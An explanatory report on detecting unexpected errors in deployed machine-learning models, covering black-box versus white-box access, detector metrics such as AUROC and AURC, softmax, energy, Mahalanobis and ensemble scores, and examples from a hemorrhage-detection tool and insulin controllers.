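# Detecting unexpected errors in black-box machine-learning systems

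## What is an unexpected error, and what can an outside detector observe?

Failure detection in machine learning means finding a deployed model's wrong outputs before the correct answers are known. It matters most where people or machines act on an output immediately, as in reading emergency scans, dosing insulin or steering a car. Often the people who bear the risk did not build the model and receive only its final answer.

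In the summer of 2021, the emergency department of a Danish hospital automatically sent its head scans to RAPID ICH, a commercial deep-learning tool for finding bleeding inside the skull. If the tool found a suspected bleed, it sent marked images back to the hospital's archive; otherwise it sent nothing. It gave no score, so an obvious bleed and a doubtful finding produced the same mark. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, later compared the tool's answers with the readings of two senior neuroradiologists. Across 844 scans, 63 of which showed a bleed, the tool caught 55 bleeds, missed 8 and marked 203 scans that had none, so a quarter of its answers were wrong. A doctor looking at a marked scan could not tell from the mark whether it was one of the 55 or one of the 203. The hospital was running version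 1.0, and the maker has since reported better figures for version 3.0.

Here, RAPID ICH is the monitored model, the machine-learning system whose errors someone wants to catch. A detector is a separate procedure that flags outputs or periods of operation in which the monitored model or its system is probably failing. Although RAPID ICH itself detects bleeds, this report uses "detector" only for the procedure that looks for its mistakes.

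An unexpected error is one of a kthat nobody foresaw in design or testing, so it has no error signature, which is a known pattern in the data that reveals a particular kind of error. An error can stop being unexpected once someone has catalogued it. When the two neuroradiologists reviewed the 203 false positives, they attributed 71 to thickening of the membrane around the brain, 58 to calcium deposits in the choroid plexus (the tissue that makes brain fluid) and 24 to tumours or the traces of surgery. The calcium errors now have a signature, because someone could write a check for a bright deposit in the choroid plexus.

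Many authors say "unknown unknown" instead, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses it for an error that the model makes with high confidence. Its example is a classifier that learned cats and dogs from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the classifier confidently labels a white dog a cat. *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2024) emphasises the missing signature, which is the sense adopted above. The abstract of *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* defines the term more narrowly, as situations absent from development and testing that do not make the data look unusual. These definitions cover different errors, because a model can make a familiar error with high confidence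 and a new one with low confidence. The confidence-based definition is also of little use to the Danish hospital, which never received a confidence score.

### Four things that people confuse

The calcium deposits are an example of a wrong output on a familiar input. Such deposits become more common with age, and the median age in the Danish cohort was 67. Nothing about the scans was strange, so a detector of strange scans would have had no basis for flagging them.

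An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the model's training data. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a carnival or a bicycle race, and notes that the literature often uses "anomaly", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably. A model can still be right about such an input. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that can answer only "ape" or "bear". It may well give the right answer for a breed of ape that was missing from its training pictures, but any answer it gives for a meerkat will be wrong.

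Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers say they want to catch wrong predictions but then test their methods on catching strange inputs. Under such a test, a method scores better for accepting a familiar input, even one the classifier got wrong. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for out-of-distribution detection generally did worse at detecting failures. Because a deployed classifier receives a mixture of familiar and strange inputs, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing detectors on that mixture.

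A gradual shift is a change in the data stream as a whole rather than in any single case. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a hospital starts to receive older patients. In concept shift, the relation between input and right answer changes, for instance because radiologists revise what they count as a bleed. The two may need different remedies, and *WATCH* (2025) describes a way to distinguish them by running two statistical monitors side by side. If the main monitor raises an alarm but the input monitor does not, concept shift is the more likely cause. Many shifts are harmless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that the usual tests on single input variables do not account for the model's performance, so they can raise an alarm when accuracy has not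 changed.

In the remaining case, the model works properly but another part of the system has broken. Maity and colleagues describe an automated insulin system with a faulty insulin cartridge. The controller computed doses on the assumption that the pump delivered them in full, but the pump delivered less. Each command could be sensible given the controller's readings, even though the patient received the wrong treatment.

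Software faults can do the same damage as hardware faults. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes a bug in Trio, an open-source insulin-dosing app, that silently dropped some of the pump's records of temporary changes to the background insulin rate. The app filled each gap with the scheduled rate, so it logged insulin that the person had never received. It then used this false log to estimate the person's sensitivity to insulin, and the error built up from one estimate to the next without a crash or warning. Checking only whether the dosing formula gave the right dose for its inputs would not have revealed the bug. Such faults are particularly hard to catch because they can also leave each individual signal within its normal range.

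### How much an outsider can see

A detector's capabilities depend heavily on what its operator can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigators of AI incidents by the material they can obtain rather than by their job, because the same party may have different access in different incidents. This classification also applies to failure detection, with small changes.

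| Access | What the detector can use | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and final outputs | A hospital with a sealed commercial tool; an outside regulator |
| Grey-box | Some scores or logs as well | A company that runs another firm's model in its own product |
| White-box | Weights and internal activations as well | The developer of the model |

Access in practice is patchier than the table shows. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention investigators who have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the instructions the model was given.

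Authors also define these categories differently, and they disagree mainly about whether a black box can return probabilities. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats a model as a black box if it returns only its output, and as a grey box if it also returns the output's probability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also classifies probabilities as grey-box access, along with limited access to internal activations. But *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a security survey, counts class probabilities as ordinary black-box outputs. Another security survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), criticizes some research for describing grey-box settings as black-box.

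The strict usage is worth keeping for failure detection because the most common baseline ranks outputs by the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen answer, and a bare "bleed" or "no bleed" label doesn't include that probability. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, when they monitored a bleed-finding product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The product returned only a yes-or-no label and the suspicious slices, and its maker had disclosed neither the architecture nor the training data.

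Methods in this literature are often called "model-agnostic", which means that they can be applied to any kind of model. Such a method may still need more than an outside detector can observe. Lakkaraju and colleagues have good reason to call their method model-agnostic, having tried it on models from decision trees to neural networks. But it needs a confidence score for every case and an oracle, meaning a person or other source that can supply the true answer for a limited number of cases. They describe the model as a black box because they use neither its internals nor its training data, though in the stricter sense their access is grey-box.

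A detector can also need only black-box access without being model-agnostic. For example, a detector that rewords a question and compares the answers is useless for a model that takes no text. Maity and colleagues say their detector is model-agnostic because they assume black-box access to the controller. This holds for the controller, which could be a neural network or a conventional control program. But the detector still requires equations for the system being controlled, such as the body's response to insulin, and a stock of error-free operating data.

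### Watching, asking, and the size of the question

Someone with black-box access can watch passively, taking the inputs and outputs as they come, or can send the model inputs of their own choosing. A hospital might resubmit a scan after rotating it by a few degrees and see whether the answer changes. Chosen queries can bring out instability that ordinary traffic would never show, but they are not always possible. Nobody should feed invented glucose readings to a controller that is connected to a patient. And a provider may update its model without notice, a problem that Dehghantanha and Homayoun stress, in which case answers from before and after the update come from different models. (The queries in the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues are of another sort, since they go to the oracle and not to the model.)

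Detectors can assess a single output or a system's performance over many cases. The doctor with a marked scan wants to know about that scan, while the head of the department may want to know whether the tool has become worse since last year. Statistical methods can detect such a decline without true labels from the new period. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement among predictive models to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data is harming performance. *Suitability Filter* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's unlabelled data has fallen below its earlier level. On one benchmark of satellite images, the test detected every drop of more than three percentage points.

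Such an alarm is valuable, but it doesn't show the doctor which outputs are wrong. If accuracy falls from 99% to 96%, the number of errors in 10,000 outputs rises from 100 to 400, and the alarm doesn't identify any of them. Conversely, a detector that flags individual cases may not reveal a slow decline unless somebody counts the flags over time.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each output a suspicion score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Each output then falls into one of four groups: errors flagged, errors missed, correct outputs flagged and correct outputs passed. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged outputs that are real errors. Medical papers also report these measures for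 the monitored model's own task, such as finding a bleed, so readers need to check whether a figure refers to the model or the detector.

A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Ranking the images by the classifier's top probability gave an AUROC of 0.923 for detecting these errors.

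The usual response to a flag is abstention: the system withholds the output or passes the case to a person. The idea goes back to Chow's "reject option" in pattern recognition. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Gogulapati used the entropy of the class probabilities (how evenly the classifier spreads probability across the classes) as the suspicion score, with a threshold designed to hold the error rate below 5%. The system kept 84.8% of the pictures, and 2.05% of those were wrong, against 7.08% with no abstention. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies the same scheme to cervical screening, keeping the most confident predictions and deferring the rest.

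AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages selective risk over every possible coverage. Sort the N outputs from least to most suspicious, and let R_k be the error rate among the first k. Then

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N,

and lower is better. Take four scans, one of them misread. If the detector ranks the misread scan as the most suspicious, the error rates run 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and the AURC is about 0.06. If it ranks the misread scan third, they run 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and the AURC is about 0.15. If it ranks the misread scan as the safest of all, they run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and the AURC jumps to 0.52.

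Researchers disagree about which summary measure to trust. In the example, even a perfect ranking left an AURC of 0.06 because the model had made an error. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) regards this dependence on the model's accuracy as a drawback, since a more accurate model gets a better curve even if the detection of its errors is no better. The paper therefore concentrates on measures such as AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC for the same property. They argue that some confidence methods alter the classifier itself, and that a method that made it worse by adding easily spotted errors could earn a higher AUROC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence, as the jump to 0.52 illustrates, and proposes a variant that counts accepted errors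 as a share of all outputs. Much of this dispute is irrelevant to a detector outside a sealed product, because the choice of detector doesn't change the model's accuracy. The relevant comparison is between detectors on the same outputs.

A hospital can't tell from any of these summaries how many of its flags will be worth reading, because that depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them wrong, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

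| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 90 of the 100 errors and raises 495 false alarms, so its precision is 90/585, or about 15%. Someone has to look at six or seven flagged cases, on average, to find one real error. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, the same detector would have a precision of 67%. At a 1% error rate, reaching even 50% precision would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%.

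The same arithmetic applies to the monitored model's own alarms. In a Danish department where 7.5% of all scans showed a bleed, Antulov and colleagues found that only 21.3% of the scans RAPID ICH flagged did. Two earlier studies had tested the tool on collections in which 52% of the scans showed a bleed. At that rate, the sensitivity and specificity measured in Denmark would have given a precision of about 78%.

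Not every paper divides false alarms by the number of correct outputs, so the denominator also needs checking. In the example above, the 495 false alarms are 5% of the correct outputs but 85% of the flagged outputs.

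## What do the usual failure detectors need from inside the model?

Most published detectors compute their suspicion scores from the monitored model's calculations. The model is usually an image classifier, which turns a picture into a label in steps. Its hidden layers convert the pixels into lists of numbers called activations. In ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, the last hidden layer produces 512 of them. The final layer computes a weighted sum of these activations for each class, which gives each class a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the model reports the class with the highest probability. Every step discards information, so a detector with access to only the later steps can compute fewer kinds of score.

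### Scores from the output

For K classes with logits f_1, …, f_K, softmax gives class i the probability

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)).

The simplest suspicion score is 1 minus the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a baseline for later methods to beat. They ranked the answers of several classifiers by top probability and measured how well the ranking separated wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and 0.87 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

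The probabilities were far too high to take at face value. The digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, and it gave random noise 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher. So the top probability can rank outputs well without being a reliable estimate of the chance that an answer is right. The ranking got much worse when the inputs were only slightly unfamiliar. A program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text gave words from weblogs an average probability of 93%, and the AUROC fell to 0.61. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, warn that such probabilities cannot guarantee that a monitor will predict failures.

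The energy score goes one step further back and uses the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

E = −log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)),

with higher energy counting as more suspicious. They argue that ordinary training pushes energy down for inputs like those in the training set, so that an unfamiliar input tends to have higher energy.

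Suppose a three-class model produces the logits (4, 1, 0) for one input and (14, 11, 10) for another. Softmax gives both inputs the same probabilities, about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. But the energies are about −4.07 and −14.07, so the first input looks much more suspicious by the energy score. The energy score therefore can't be computed through an interface that returns only probabilities, and if the interface returns only a label, the softmax score can't be computed either.

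Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. In the example, −4.07 + 4 and −14.07 + 14 both come to about −0.07. For familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so adding them cancels part of the signal. In their real example, a classifier gave top probabilities of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

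Probabilities do preserve the differences between logits. The logarithm of 0.936/0.047 is 3, the gap between the first two logits in both cases. Anyone who receives all the probabilities can therefore compute the margin between the top two classes, compute the entropy of the distribution, or apply temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme. If the interface rounds the probabilities to 1.00 and 0.00, these methods no longer work either.

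Research on unfamiliar inputs often reports FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Although FPR stands for "false positive rate", FPR95 measures the detector's misses, not the false-alarm rate defined earlier. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues found that energy reduced the average FPR95 over six collections of unfamiliar images from 51.0% to 33.0%. The advantage depended partly on the measure. On photographs of textures, the detector accepted fewer images at that threshold when it used energy (52.8% against 59.3%), but its AUROC was lower (0.852 against 0.885).

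### Distances between activations

A detector with access to the activations can check whether a new input lies close to the training data as the model represents it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, did this with the Mahalanobis distance. Their method runs the labelled training set through the model and records the activations h. It averages them within each class c to get a centre μ_c, and it estimates one covariance matrix Σ that describes how activations spread around their class centres. The suspicion score for a new input is the squared distance to the nearest centre,

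D = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training examples vary little. In a model with two uncorrelated activations whose variances are 4 and 1, an input 2 units from the centre has D = 2²/4 = 1 if it deviates along the first activation and D = 2²/1 = 4 if it deviates along the second.

Much of the performance of Lee and colleagues' detector came from still deeper access to the model. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The top probability caught 32.5% of the house numbers, and the basic Mahalanobis score caught 54.5%. They then changed each pixel slightly to move the image towards its nearest class centre, which made familiar and unfamiliar images easier to separate. This raised the detection rate to 92.3%, and also using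 activations from every layer raised it to 96.4%. Finding the right direction for each pixel requires gradients, the rates at which the score changes with each pixel. An earlier method, ODIN, used a similar change to raise the top softmax probability, so it also needs gradients even though its score comes from the output.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of activations. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption on real activations and found that it failed. Their alternative scales every activation vector to length 1, giving z = h/‖h‖, and stores the vectors of all the training images. The suspicion score for a new input z* is its distance to the k-th closest stored vector,

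r_k = ‖z* − z_(k)‖.

For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50 and 50,000 training images. The method needs no class labels.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis and 38.0% for energy, but the ranking varied by dataset. Mahalanobis missed only 9.2% of house numbers, while nearest neighbour missed 28.0%. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, energy missed 42.8%, nearest neighbour 47.8% and Mahalanobis 83.5%.

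Sun and colleagues call their method "model-agnostic" because it works with different network designs and training methods, but it requires the activations for each new input and a stored vector for every training image.

Several newer methods alter the activations before computing a score. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes ReAct, which clips large activations, and ASH, which prunes some and rescales the rest. Researchers usually feed the altered activations through the final layer and compute the energy of the resulting logits, which requires the final layer's weights as well as the activations.

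### Disagreement under dropout and among retrained copies

The scores described so far come from one run of one fixed model. Another approach is to vary the model slightly and look for inputs where its answers change.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network T times. Each pass t gives a set of probabilities p(t), and the detector averages them:

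p̄ = (p(1) + … + p(T)) / T.

A common suspicion score is the entropy of the average, H(p̄) = −Σ p̄_i log p̄_i. To isolate disagreement between passes, the detector subtracts the average of their individual entropies. Suppose two passes on a two-class problem give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. Each pass has an entropy of 0.33, so the disagreement is about 0.37. If both passes had given (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same, but the disagreement would be zero because both passes give the same probabilities.

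The operator must be able to run the network with dropout switched on, which no ordinary prediction service offers. The network also needs dropout in a suitable place. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes attaching a new final section with dropout, training it for 100 rounds and then running 20 random passes per input.

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, replaces the random passes with copies of the model trained separately from different random starting weights. The detector averages their probabilities with the same formula. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) says that ensembles give better uncertainty estimates than dropout, but multiply the compute needed to train and run the model by the number of copies. Ensembles also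 require the training data and recipe, unlike a comparison with models that other people trained independently.

The performance of other detectors can also vary between retrained copies of the same model. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports results for five copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. ODIN's FPR95 for detecting unfamiliar nature photographs was 53.0% on one copy and 56.6% on another.

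### What each method requires

| Method | What it reads for each input | Gradients | Training data | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | Top probability | No | No | No |
| Entropy, margin | All class probabilities | No | No | No |
| Largest logit, energy | Logits | No | No | No |
| ODIN | All class probabilities | Yes | No | No |
| ReAct, ASH | Activations, then logits recomputed from altered activations | No | For ReAct's clipping level | No |
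| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | For the optional nudge | Yes, with labels | No |
| Nearest neighbour | Activations | No | Yes | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Probabilities from repeated passes with dropout on | No | If retraining | If the model has no suitable dropout |
| Deep ensemble | Labels or probabilities from every copy | No | Yes | Yes |

Every method in the table also needs some ordinary inputs for setting its threshold, but these don't have to come from the training set.

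None of these methods can work from a single label from the monitored model. An ensemble can work by comparing only labels, but the user must be able to train the copies. The Danish hospital therefore could not use any of these methods. Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can compute energy immediately, but needs a substitute set of labelled images to compute a Mahalanobis distance.

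The output scores also work only for classifiers. An insulin controller that returns a dose has no class probabilities, so softmax and energy scores can't be computed for it, even with full access to the model.

### More access does not always find more errors

For ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, recent comparisons favour the scores that need the least access. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. All 56 had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, but with different training recipes. The study measured how well each detector separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated each of those groups from images of unknown classes. These are average AUROCs for three of the detectors:

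| Detector | Right vs wrong answers | Right answers vs unfamiliar images | Wrong answers vs unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM uses statistics of the activations from shallow to deep layers, so it needs the most access of the three. It had the second-best average rank of all 21 detectors for unfamiliar images but was no better than chance at finding wrong answers. On this evidence, GRAM would be little help with errors like RAPID ICH's with calcium deposits. The top probability tends to be low both for unfamiliar images and for familiar ones the model gets wrong. This is a weakness only if the aim is to tell those two groups apart.

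Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, reached a similar result with 22 scores and two very different network designs. Scores computed from the probabilities were best at finding misclassified images in both designs. For unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the design. On convolutional networks (the older design), energy and the largest logit did best when the images were fairly close to the training classes, and scores based on the geometry of the activations did better when they were further away. On vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an activation vector did not fit the main patterns in the training activations.

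*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and also concludes that elaborate methods rarely beat the simple output scores at detecting failures. One exception is in *SpatialUQ* (2026), which tested 14 methods on a chest X-ray model and counted as failures the quarter of images with the largest squared errors in the predicted probabilities. Low confidence detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than chance, because the model tended to be more confident on the images it handled badly. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.78. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for ImageNet because the test penalised badly wrong probabilities and not just wrong labels.

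### Rankings change with the model and the data

Monte Carlo dropout did little better than chance on the same X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.54. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) studied systems that decode imagined movements from brain signals. There, Monte Carlo dropout beat every other method, including softmax, energy, nearest neighbour and a deep ensemble, while energy and softmax were statistically indistinguishable.

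The best score can change from one classifier to the next, even on the same test images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set whose real subject belongs to none of its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Such images are hard because they resemble a known class closely enough to have fooled the original human checkers. The table gives the FPR95 for four of the eight classifiers, with the lowest figure in each row in bold.

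| Classifier | Highest softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **85.8%** | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 74.5% | **69.2%** | 83.5% |
| EVA-02-L | 70.5% | 67.2% | **66.7%** | 75.3% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | **70.8%** | 93.0% | 84.0% |

Small changes to a method can matter more than the choice between families of methods. On DINOv3-7B, scaling the activations to equal length before computing the Mahalanobis distance cut the FPR95 from 93.0% to 74.8%, and a further adjustment cut it to 64.4%. That was the best result among the 168 pairings of these eight classifiers with 21 detectors, but the detector still missed almost two-thirds of the unfamiliar images.

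The choice of test images matters at least as much. With EVA-02-L as the classifier, the best detector missed 1.2% of unfamiliar plant photographs from another collection, but 65.0% of the 655 hard images. Seven different detectors each had the lowest FPR95 on at least one of 14 older collections. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) had already reported a similar reversal on a single ImageNet classifier. Energy did worse than temperature-scaled softmax on unfamiliar images that resembled the training classes (AUROC 0.759 against 0.771) but better on less similar ones (0.895 against 0.876).

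Whether energy or the top probability works better can also depend on how the model learned its classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) reports tests on bird photographs with classifiers that learned the species in successive batches. Energy did better than the top probability with five batches (0.838 versus 0.793) but worse with twenty (0.734 versus 0.796).

Krumpl and colleagues estimated that the type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC across their study. The pairing of training recipe and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone. SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best average rank but lost much of its advantage on some models with modern training recipes. For heavily customised models, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or statistical summaries of the activations. This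 advice is hard for a buyer to apply without knowing how the vendor trained the model, and it requires access to activations, which a buyer who sees only outputs doesn't have.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose detectors without any unfamiliar test images. They took eight measurements of how tightly a model's training activations cluster by class and how well the clusters line up with the final layer's weights. A simple statistical model used these to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors. When it was fitted on one convolutional network and applied to another, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than with the strongest fixed choice. On 47 ImageNet models, though, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. The measurements require the training data, the activations and the final-layer weights, so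 even choosing a detector this way needs white-box access.

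## Why do detectors miss errors they were not designed for?

Every detector relies on some assumption about what an error looks like, which even full access to the model does not settle. Many designers start from errors they have already seen or can imagine. Others assume that a model goes wrong when its input is unfamiliar. Both approaches catch real errors but miss others, and researchers have measured some of these gaps.

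### Rules and injected faults

The simplest approach is to write down what must not happen. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared several detectors for controllers that read a glucose sensor every five minutes and set the dose of an insulin pump. One detector, based on general medical guidelines, raised an alarm if glucose left the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, changed too fast, or stayed unusually low or high for more than about 25 minutes. It missed 32% of hazards on patients from one simulator, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. On patients from another simulator, it missed none but had a false-alarm rate of 99%.

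Zhou and colleagues then wrote 12 rules that take more of the situation into account. One forbids the controller to cut insulin while glucose is above its target and rising, if the insulin already active in the body is falling and below some threshold. Medical knowledge can supply the form of such a rule, but the right threshold varies from patient to patient. To set it, the researchers needed examples of the controller going wrong, so they deliberately corrupted it, a method called fault injection. Their software set the controller's variables to zero, froze them, pushed them to their highest or lowest allowed values, or added errors to them. They used it in 8,820 simulated twelve-hour runs on each simulator. On the first simulator, about a third of these runs led to dangerously high or low glucose.

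The researchers scored each detector by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. On the first simulator, the rules with fitted thresholds scored 0.97. A decision tree and two neural networks, all trained on the same injected faults, scored between 0.81 and 0.88. The researchers then tested the detectors on runs with no injected faults, which could still be dangerous because the controller sometimes let glucose drift out of the safe range. The F1 of the trained classifiers fell by at least 48.9%, while the F1 of the rules fell by only 3.9%.

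Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the faulty data. Part of it may have another cause. Hazards are presumably rarer when nobody injects faults, and rarer hazards lower a detector's precision even without overfitting. This effect would have been larger for the classifiers, because they already raised more false alarms than the rules.

The rules also benefited from using injected faults to set their thresholds. With thresholds fitted only to fault-free data, they gave no alarm in 9% of the simulations where they should have. The experiment did not reserve any type of fault for testing, so the score of 0.97 describes performance on faults like those used to set the thresholds.

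Later work has kept the list of faults and improved the response to them. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) simulated four kinds of attack or fault, which they matched to product recalls and reported security weaknesses. Their system predicts the path of glucose levels and changes the insulin command if that path enters a dangerous region. It prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for a rules-only method and 52.7% for a data-only one.

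Both insulin detectors look for a dangerous outcome rather than a particular cause, so they can catch some faults that nobody listed. However, both research teams assume that the sensor readings are correct or protected by some other method. The rules also use an estimate of active insulin based on past deliveries. If a faulty cartridge delivers less than the log records, the estimate will be too high, and a rule that requires low active insulin may never apply.

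### Leaving out a whole type of failure

A fairer way to test how a detector handles unexpected errors is to remove one type of failure from its training data and then test it on that type. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) did this for detectors of attacks on industrial control systems. Researchers had reported detection rates above 99%, but they had usually trained and tested the detectors on the same types of attack. When the study excluded an attack type from training, detection rates for some types fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

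Attacks differ from accidental errors, and these figures are for the attack types with the largest drops in detection. Even so, they show that a detector that scores above 99% can do far worse on a new kind of failure. A buyer who sees such a score should ask whether the test included any type of failure that was absent from training.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and call something new when it isn't. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examined a detector for a model that sorts scanned documents. The test treated memos as the unfamiliar class, and the detector's AUROC was 0.326, far worse than chance. But the model had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference set of normal documents also contained them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose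 to 0.911.

The same study measured how much examples of the unfamiliar class help. Balachandran gave a simple linear classifier the detector's measurements and labels showing which inputs were unfamiliar. Across 19 correctly constructed tests, this classifier separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without the labels matched it. In the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the AUROC was 0.88 with labels and between 0.51 and 0.60 without. The measurements contained most of the information needed to recognise these posts, but without examples the detectors had no basis for selecting the differences that mattered, as is also the case when an error is unexpected.

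### Training on sample outliers

If examples help so much, one remedy is to supply examples of unfamiliar inputs in advance. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, does this while training the classifier itself. It minimises

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over normal examples + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers,

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, u gives every class the same probability and α sets the weight of the outliers. The first term rewards right answers on normal examples, and the second rewards maximum uncertainty on outliers. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that outliers fully representative of those in deployment are hard to find, so researchers use a large and varied collection as a stand-in. For text, this may be C4, a huge collection of web pages.

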